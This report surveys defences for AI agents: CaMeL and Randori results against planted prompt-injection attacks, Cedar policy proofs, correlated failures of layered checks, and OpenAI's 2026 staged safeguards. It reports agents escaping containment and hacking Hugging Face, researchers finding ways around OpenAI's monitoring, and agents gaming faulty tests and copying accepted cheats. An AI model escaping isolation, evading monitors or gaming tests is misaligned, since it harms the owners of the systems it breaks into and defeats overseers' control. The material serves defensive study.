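CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. Tags carry over to derived values, so an address extracted from the notes counts as coming from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their tags to a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny". One policy lets the agent email a document only to people who may already read it. The attacker's address fails this test, so the system can refuse or ask the user.

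### Results with and without the policies

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants attacks in the data. Each banking task has nine attacks. The researchers planned three runs of every combination of task and attack, but some of the CaMeL runs did not finish. They also tested their own agent, Randori.

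| System | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

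Even with the policies off, CaMeL defeated 617 of 622 attacks just by keeping the planning model away from outside text. In about two-thirds of the combinations of user task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan for the task would never call. Turning the policies on stopped every attack but roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that CaMeL completed.

The policies may help more than this benchmark shows, because its attacks are a fixed set, and an attacker who knew how CaMeL works would target the data rather than the plan. The reduction in completed tasks is also uncertain because it is based on only 16 tasks, but other evidence supports it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in its AgentDojo test and completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the rival system that the paper proposes, completed 59.

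*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a more favourable summary of CaMeL's original evaluation, reporting that CaMeL nearly eliminated attacks with comparable task performance. The reruns suggest that this result depends heavily on which policies are in force. Part of the loss in task performance also comes from testing without a user, who could have approved some of the blocked steps. But asking a user would bring back approval prompts, and Debenedetti and colleagues themselves list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations, along with the work of writing and maintaining policies.

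### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL controls where information goes but doesn't check whether it is true. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, and an attacker has replaced the bill, following the user's instruction means paying the attacker. This is the same problem as Acme's forged invoice, and it accounts for both successful attacks on Randori and one of the two in CaMeL's own evaluation. Debenedetti and colleagues placed it outside the threats they meant to address.

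CaMeL's interpreter has not been proved correct either, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in how it tracks secret and untrusted data. In a simplified example of one gap, a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the flag stays unmarked, and anyone who reads it learns that the balance is high. Another, simpler gap was that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer piece of text.

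Garby and colleagues closed such gaps by designing a small programming language for agents and proving in Lean that secrets cannot influence what an outsider receives, except through whether the program finishes. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including those a language model writes, and applies to the interpreter that actually runs the agent.

Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL with its policies on, partly because its plans can "endorse" an untrusted value, or declare it acceptable for a protected action such as a payment. Without endorsement, Randori completed 30 of 48 tasks with the model Qwen3.7-plus, down from 36. But the planning model writes the endorsements, and the theorem does not stop it from endorsing too much. Both successful attacks on Randori relied on an endorsement, and the forged-bill attack failed when Garby and colleagues removed endorsement.

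Protecting each agent separately does not fully protect a group of them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that puts text from a database into a request to a second agent. The first agent treats the text as untrusted data, but the second treats the whole request as its user's instruction. In the paper's tests, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded when the agents exchanged instructions and data through separate channels, though they then completed fewer tasks.

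Each CaMeL policy checks a single tool call, which leaves the problem of harmful sequences of calls. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. In its example, a security team requires an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite diagram of its possible steps and uses a model checker to examine every path through it. If a path reaches the disconnection without approval, the checker returns that path, and the planning model uses it to repair the plan. The diagram can allow more repetitions of a loop than would actually occur, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

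Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to these agents with a moderate amount of extra computation, but its defences did not reliably distinguish fake cookie banners from real ones. A fake banner can change where the agent clicks without changing its plan.

### What the Cedar proofs establish

CaMeL's policies are ordinary Python functions, which software cannot easily analyse. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed the open-source language Cedar for writing authorisation rules that people can read and software can analyse. A Cedar rule permits or forbids someone to take an action on something, under stated conditions. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks agents' tool calls against such rules at a gateway outside the agent.

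Acme might write one rule that permits its agent to make payments of up to $25,000, and another that forbids payments to any supplier whose bank details changed in the past week. Cedar allows a request only when at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, so it refuses a payment if both of Acme's rules apply or if neither does.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of Cedar written in Lean and proofs that the model has seven properties. The proofs show, among other things, that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, that Cedar allows nothing without a "permit" rule, that the order of the rules doesn't affect the result, and that Cedar always reaches a decision.

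When a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule. If Acme's "forbid" rule misspelled the field for the date of the last change, Cedar could ignore the rule and let the payment through. So before anyone uses a rule, a program called the validator compares it with a list of valid names and types. The longest proof by Disselkoen and colleagues shows that a rule the validator accepts will never cause a type error, as long as the requests match the list too.

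These proofs cover the 1,673-line Lean model, not the production program, which had about 15,700 lines of Rust in 2024. Assurance for real Cedar decisions therefore also depends on testing. AWS runs both the model and the production program on millions of random inputs every day and compares the results. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more. The tests missed at least one important bug, in the production code that checks group membership, because no generated input triggered it.

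### What the proofs leave to the policy's author

A policy engine can apply its rules correctly to false information. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The agent supplies that date in its request, so a wrong date can get a refund approved unless the refund system checks it. The customer's status is more reliable in this example because it comes from a login credential that the model cannot alter.

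The rule itself may also be wrong. AWS customers can describe a rule in English and have a language model draft it in Cedar. An analysis tool then turns the draft into a mathematical formula and looks for conditions that are always true or never true. For example, it would catch a refund rule that requires a customer to be both "gold" and "platinum" when its writer meant either.

The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and an editor narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The tool reports that the new version is more permissive, since an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. The tool cannot determine whether Acme's limit should be $25,000 or $2,500, because both are valid rules.

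Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't add up an agent's spending by itself. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a separate language that builds on Cedar and whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a pitfall that AWS points out. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers instead, blocks the third. Rules about history are harder to get right, and Cedar's analysis tools don't work on them.

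### Blocking an action and finishing the task

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the review of 38 studies, supports checking actions as they happen and calls runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on agents. One monitor, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and took only milliseconds per rule. But such monitors guarantee the safety of only single steps or short sequences, because they cannot check actions that the agent has not yet proposed.

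The "verifier tax" is the review's term for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. The term comes from a study of transactions in which a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked the direct route, agents often made up customer identifiers to get past the authentication check, and some tasks ended in a loop of failed attempts.

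The review rates the certainty of this evidence as "Very Low" because it comes from one study in one domain. The study used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Small models fail many such tasks even without a monitor, so the 5 per cent figure does not measure how many failures blocking causes. The review nevertheless says the finding "falsifies" the assumption that blocking unsafe actions is enough, which is too strong for evidence it rates so low.

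Results from Agent-C, another system in the review, suggest that enforcing rules need not reduce the share of tasks completed. Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted action while the model is writing its request, instead of rejecting the request afterwards. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. This resembles the Simplex architecture more closely than a bare refusal does, because the system has a safe action to take next.

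### Whether the opposition disappears

Proof and permission are largely compatible in the check itself, because a proof can cover how the check applies a rule that people have chosen. The remaining disagreement is about the policy, which greatly affects both safety and usefulness. In the banking tests, CaMeL with its policies on stopped every attack but left most tasks undone, while Randori finished far more tasks but sometimes paid a forged bill. People can use a theorem to describe what each choice guarantees, but they still have to decide which risk they prefer.

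In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) argue that writing such rules is the weak point of AI oversight. They imagine a financial firm whose assistant summarises news for client briefings. An attacker plants an instruction in a news story, the assistant drafts an email telling a client to wire money, and a busy manager sends it. Nobody had written a rule that news may inform a summary but may not produce recommendations, although the firm could have enforced one. Kumar and Jha add that Cedar does not naturally express rules like this, which govern what a model's output may contain.

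Moving the dispute to the policy is still progress, because a policy is short enough to read and a company can examine one rule carefully instead of asking an employee to approve hundreds of actions. But language models now draft some of the rules, and a proof about Cedar does not protect against a rule that is valid but has the wrong meaning. Tolmach and Klaus found the same gap between valid and correct specifications. In a test that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites, 96.1 per cent of the planning problems that GPT-4o, an old model, put into a formal language were valid, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning.

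Trying a rule on real cases gives some evidence of whether it makes the right decisions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, customers can run a Dogwood rule in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. Acme could run a new spending cap this way for a month and ask Jane to look at every payment it would have refused and a sample of those it would have allowed.

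## Whether several checks fail together: the Knight–Leveson experiment

Acme could send each payment through a proved rule, a classifier and a human approver, each of which would miss some bad payments. Acme can multiply the three error rates and conclude that almost nothing gets past all of them only if the checks fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for separately written programs and found it false.

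### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose two checks each miss 1 forged invoice in 100. If they are independent, the second catches 99 of every 100 forgeries that the first misses, so together they miss 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a false supplier record that both checks rely on. Out of a million forged invoices, each check misses 10,000, and 1,000 of these get past both because of the false record. The first check's other 9,000 misses are independent of the second check, which misses about 0.9 per cent of them, or 81. Together the checks miss 1,081 in a million, or about 1 in 925.

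A third check of the same kind would reduce the 81 to about one but leave the 1,000, so the combined rate would improve only to about 1 in 1,000. Adding more such checks could not improve it further. By contrast, three independent checks would miss one in a million.

Checks can also fail together without sharing any flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that when one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose a tenth of forgeries are expert work, and each check misses a tenth of those and catches all the others. Each check misses 1 forgery in 100 overall, but both miss 1 in 1,000. If forgers learn to send only expert work, 1 in 10 gets past each check and 1 in 100 gets past both.

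### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Airbus already used a two-version system to control the A310's slats and flaps. The system disconnected if the two programs disagreed. Reliability calculations for such systems usually assumed that the versions failed independently.

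In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence system. The program tests radar echoes against 15 conditions, most of them geometrical, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

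Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 of the students' programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs.

If the versions failed independently, we could use their individual failure rates to calculate the chance that none fails on a given input and the chance that exactly one does. Subtracting both from one gives the chance that two or more fail. By this calculation, two or more versions would fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

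Some pairs overlapped far more than this average suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs in total, so chance alone would probably have produced no overlap.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the students' mathematics, not on the specification, which they had refined after an earlier experiment.

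### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a careless version of the method, with a small program, inadequate testing and too casual a development process. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

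Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that researchers should count how often programs fail together, rather than how many identical faults they share. A vote fails when a majority of the programs fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. The UCLA researchers had not reported how often this happened. Their 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ.

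A larger study led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, supported Knight and Leveson. Four universities produced 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and these programs did not fail independently either. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the study.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, since their critics had not tested it. But they never claimed that redundancy was useless, and it helped in their own experiment. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority of three failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed on about one. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

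### AI programmers and AI judges

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used the original specification and obtained 48 acceptable programs, written by various models in three programming languages.

| | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
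| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures per million, one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Different agents made this mistake in all three languages.

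Voting was a good defence against one very bad program. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. But voting could not correct a mistake that two programs in a group shared, because they outvoted the third even when it was right.

Mixing models helps to some extent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24 per cent when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

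Models also make the same errors outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors are a problem for companies that use one model to check another. When models graded other models' answers, each tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

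Newer evidence suggests that language models also tend to fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Some of the agreement in such studies may come from ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key. The studies also test knowledge, so they don't show how often an agent and the classifier supervising it would both misjudge a dangerous action.

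### Cheating that spreads between agents

Knight and Leveson kept their programmers apart, but AI agents often work from shared files, where one agent's behaviour can influence the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test.

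Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if the system had not already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied an accepted one.

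The effect varied widely between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 Luna agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results still show that agents which behave well in separate tests may fail together once they share a record, and a company that tests each agent alone would miss this.

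### Why testing cannot show that failures are very rare

For moderate failure rates, a company can avoid the question of independence by testing all its checks together. If a system fails on a proportion p of cases, the chance that it gets through n random cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e⁻ⁿᵖ, which is 5 per cent when np is about 3. So a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p.

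For a rate of 1 in 100, that means 300 trials. For 1 in 10,000, the rate Acme might claim for two independent checks, it means testing 30,000 forged invoices with none getting past both. Regulators of civil aircraft require some systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a requirement ten times stricter and calculated that even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

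Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. They argue that if a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, a person with no prior opinion about it should give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. Anyone much more confident must have other evidence.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate versions does not avoid this problem because, as Butler and Finelli point out, the calculation depends on the versions failing independently. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, a majority fails about three times in a trillion. Testing each version would take about 3 million runs, which is feasible. But confirming independence would mean measuring how often two versions fail together. Those joint failures would have to be as rare as failures of the whole system, so measuring them would take as long as testing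 the whole system.

### What this means for proof and for layers

The limits of testing are a strong argument for proof. A proof of Acme's two-signature rule covers every sequence of requests, so nobody has to estimate a tiny failure rate from a sample. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The recent proofs about compression libraries and the Signal app suggest some now do.

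A proof can fail for reasons that more checking by the same method would not reveal, such as a wrong specification. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such figures, it is hard to judge how much confidence to place in a proof.

Defenders of layered checks can reply that layers don't have to be independent to be useful. Voting greatly reduced failures in both the student and the AI experiments, and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough for many decisions. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that where nobody can demonstrate an extremely low failure rate, society could openly accept a less demanding requirement, at least at first. The requirement would then rest on a political decision about acceptable risk instead of a technical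 claim that the evidence cannot support.

Proof can also be combined with layered checks without assuming that the checks fail independently. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed systems that pair an ordinary check with one so simple that it may be perfect, in that it never fails. Suppose tests show that the ordinary check misses 1 case in 1,000, and engineers judge, after a proof, that there is a 1 per cent chance the simple check is imperfect. If it is perfect, it catches everything the ordinary check misses. If it is imperfect, at worst it misses all the same cases. The chance that both miss a given case is therefore at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* notes that any engineer can do this calculation. Justifying the 1 per cent is harder, particularly if one mistaken specification could make both estimates wrong.

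### Making checks differ

Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. Designers of checks on AI can do the same, starting with the information each check uses. For Acme, the warehouse's delivery record is a useful second source only if it is compiled independently of the invoice. If warehouse staff copy the quantities from the invoice, the record will match even a forged one.

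Checks can also use different methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways for countries to verify that others are following rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use external devices that monitor the chips' communications or power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. A flaw in a chip would not stop an employee from reporting a violation. But some of these methods share weaknesses. For example, a small, loyal group of conspirators could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Many of the technical devices also do not exist yet.

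Different incentives may matter even when two checks use the same AI model. Many GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when their job was to get a program accepted, but Vaid's reviewer, which was also GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected nearly every cheat. Giving a model or a person the job of finding faults therefore seems to help, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack. Human reviewers who depend on the company they review also have a reason to ignore faults they find.

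Finally, checkers need enough authority to act on what they find. The honest agents in Vaid's experiments could warn their teammates but could not reverse an acceptance. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Giving several reviewers the power to block an action offers more protection but causes more delay. One bad decision can still defeat every check if the same executive can overrule all the reviewers.

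## Staged approval inside an AI company: OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI puts its models through several checks before giving them more freedom, and its own managers oversee nearly all of them. In 2026 it twice paused part of its training after agents escaped from the environments meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the layers of checks the company now uses from training to public release.

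### From the Hugging Face incident to the second pause

In early July, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolation meant to hold them and broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

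The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Tests before release would therefore have given no protection. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned 18 months earlier that such tests do not catch a model that misbehaves during training or while employees use it.

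OpenAI responded by stopping its most capable models from running in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could restart. On 7 August, the company added that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

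METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported that two outside researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring, and that the company was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they began testing. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run with tools. By then it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools.

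On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical, the company's top category for cyber risk, which no earlier model had reached. With the right tools, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The same document judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and the model was on the market by 11 September, five weeks after the first warning.

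The second pause followed almost immediately, after a research model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff are expected to pause the job if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

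OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

### What a model must pass before it gets more access

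The November document describes four kinds of protection that OpenAI combines. OpenAI trains its models to behave as intended, which it calls alignment. It isolates them from systems they should not reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the models do. If one protection fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

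| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI requires first | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring that match the model's abilities | Isolation, monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, company messages, source code and internal systems | Tests of the model's behaviour and of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
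| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | More safety tests, a review of alerts from staff use, and outside testing of the most capable models | Alignment, classifiers, later investigation |

OpenAI isolates research most tightly because it does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm there. Models in training have not finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that nobody inspects individually. Researchers also run them at a scale that customers rarely use, in one case putting 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

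OpenAI continually tests this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a sensible check on current models, since a similar model in training would probably miss any weakness that none of them can find. It is weaker evidence about the next model, which may be better at finding weaknesses. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company did not claim that its isolation was impossible to breach.

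Moving a model from research to staff use is a large step, because its actions can then affect the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its products. Some of the required tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of real work in Codex, the company's coding agent, to measure how the model tends to behave. OpenAI also tests how easily a model can be monitored. A model that writes down its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing it down.

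OpenAI based one of these tests on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced a known kind of misbehaviour. But 19 days after OpenAI published the result, an unreleased research model got out of its training environment. Success on a test modelled on an earlier incident is therefore a poor basis for relaxing the isolation.

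Staff use can reveal problems that testing misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited group of employees tried out a model trained for long tasks. They encountered new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused their access and used the failures to write new tests. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) explains that the model's persistence made it useful but also gave it more chances to do things its users had not asked for. If OpenAI had gone straight from tests to public release, its customers would have discovered the failures.

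Public release brings in users who want to use the model for harm, so OpenAI also looks for misuse after it happens, when it can connect activity across several accounts. It gives some abilities only to people it has vetted, through Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. OpenAI thus applies layered authorisation to its customers, with stricter checks for more dangerous abilities.

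### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage. Under the 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling severe risks, the group makes recommendations and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. A Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversees the process. OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

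The advisory group resembles a colleague who can advise Acme's finance director against a payment but can't block it, while the board committee resembles a second signatory who can refuse. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. Because its members are not supposed to consider shareholders' profits, the committee is the more independent check, provided it receives enough information to disagree with management and is willing to do so.

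### How OpenAI stops a running job

After the failed shutdown in September, OpenAI built a central system that can halt any of its frontier research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room works. A monitoring model examines another model's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alert or pause the job directly. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to avoid checking every request afresh. OpenAI is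 trying to eliminate the delay.

The software that produces the model's output enforces a halt, so the halt works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, all requests from frontier research jobs are refused until it returns. He and Yu's broker likewise refuses when it cannot obtain the latest revocation number.

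The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor orders a halt. On 20 September the alert and its acknowledgement took up to 18 minutes, so even with a working Control Room the model could have been online for nearly 19 minutes. That would still have been far better than almost three hours. A faster switch would not shorten the time spent noticing the problem and deciding that it is real, which makes up most of the remaining delay.

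In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. To limit this cost, OpenAI uses simple detectors to check a model's internal activity at every step and sends only suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators.

The halting rule is the part of this system best suited to formal verification. "No frontier job receives output more than 35 seconds after a halt order" is a precise specification, and meeting it depends on software and clocks. It is much harder to specify when an agent's behaviour justifies a halt.

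### What outsiders learn afterwards

OpenAI says it investigates every safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses failures when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company also searches for them itself. If people disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The same group advises on whether models are safe enough, so it can end up deciding whether to publish failures involving models it advised on.

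The company's record on disclosure is mixed. It disclosed the 20 September escape within a week, including the failure of its own shutdown. But TechSpot describes an agent that bypassed restrictions on an Australian health-statistics website in June, which the authorities did not learn about until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. The three-month delay still matters, because a website's owner cannot check for damage until it knows about the incident.

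### Safety cases as an aspiration

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

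OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in older industries, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. This is especially hard during training, which keeps changing the model, whereas an aircraft's design stays fixed until engineers change it. Evidence about one version of the model may not apply to a later one, so the safety case has to include a way of detecting when it is out of date.

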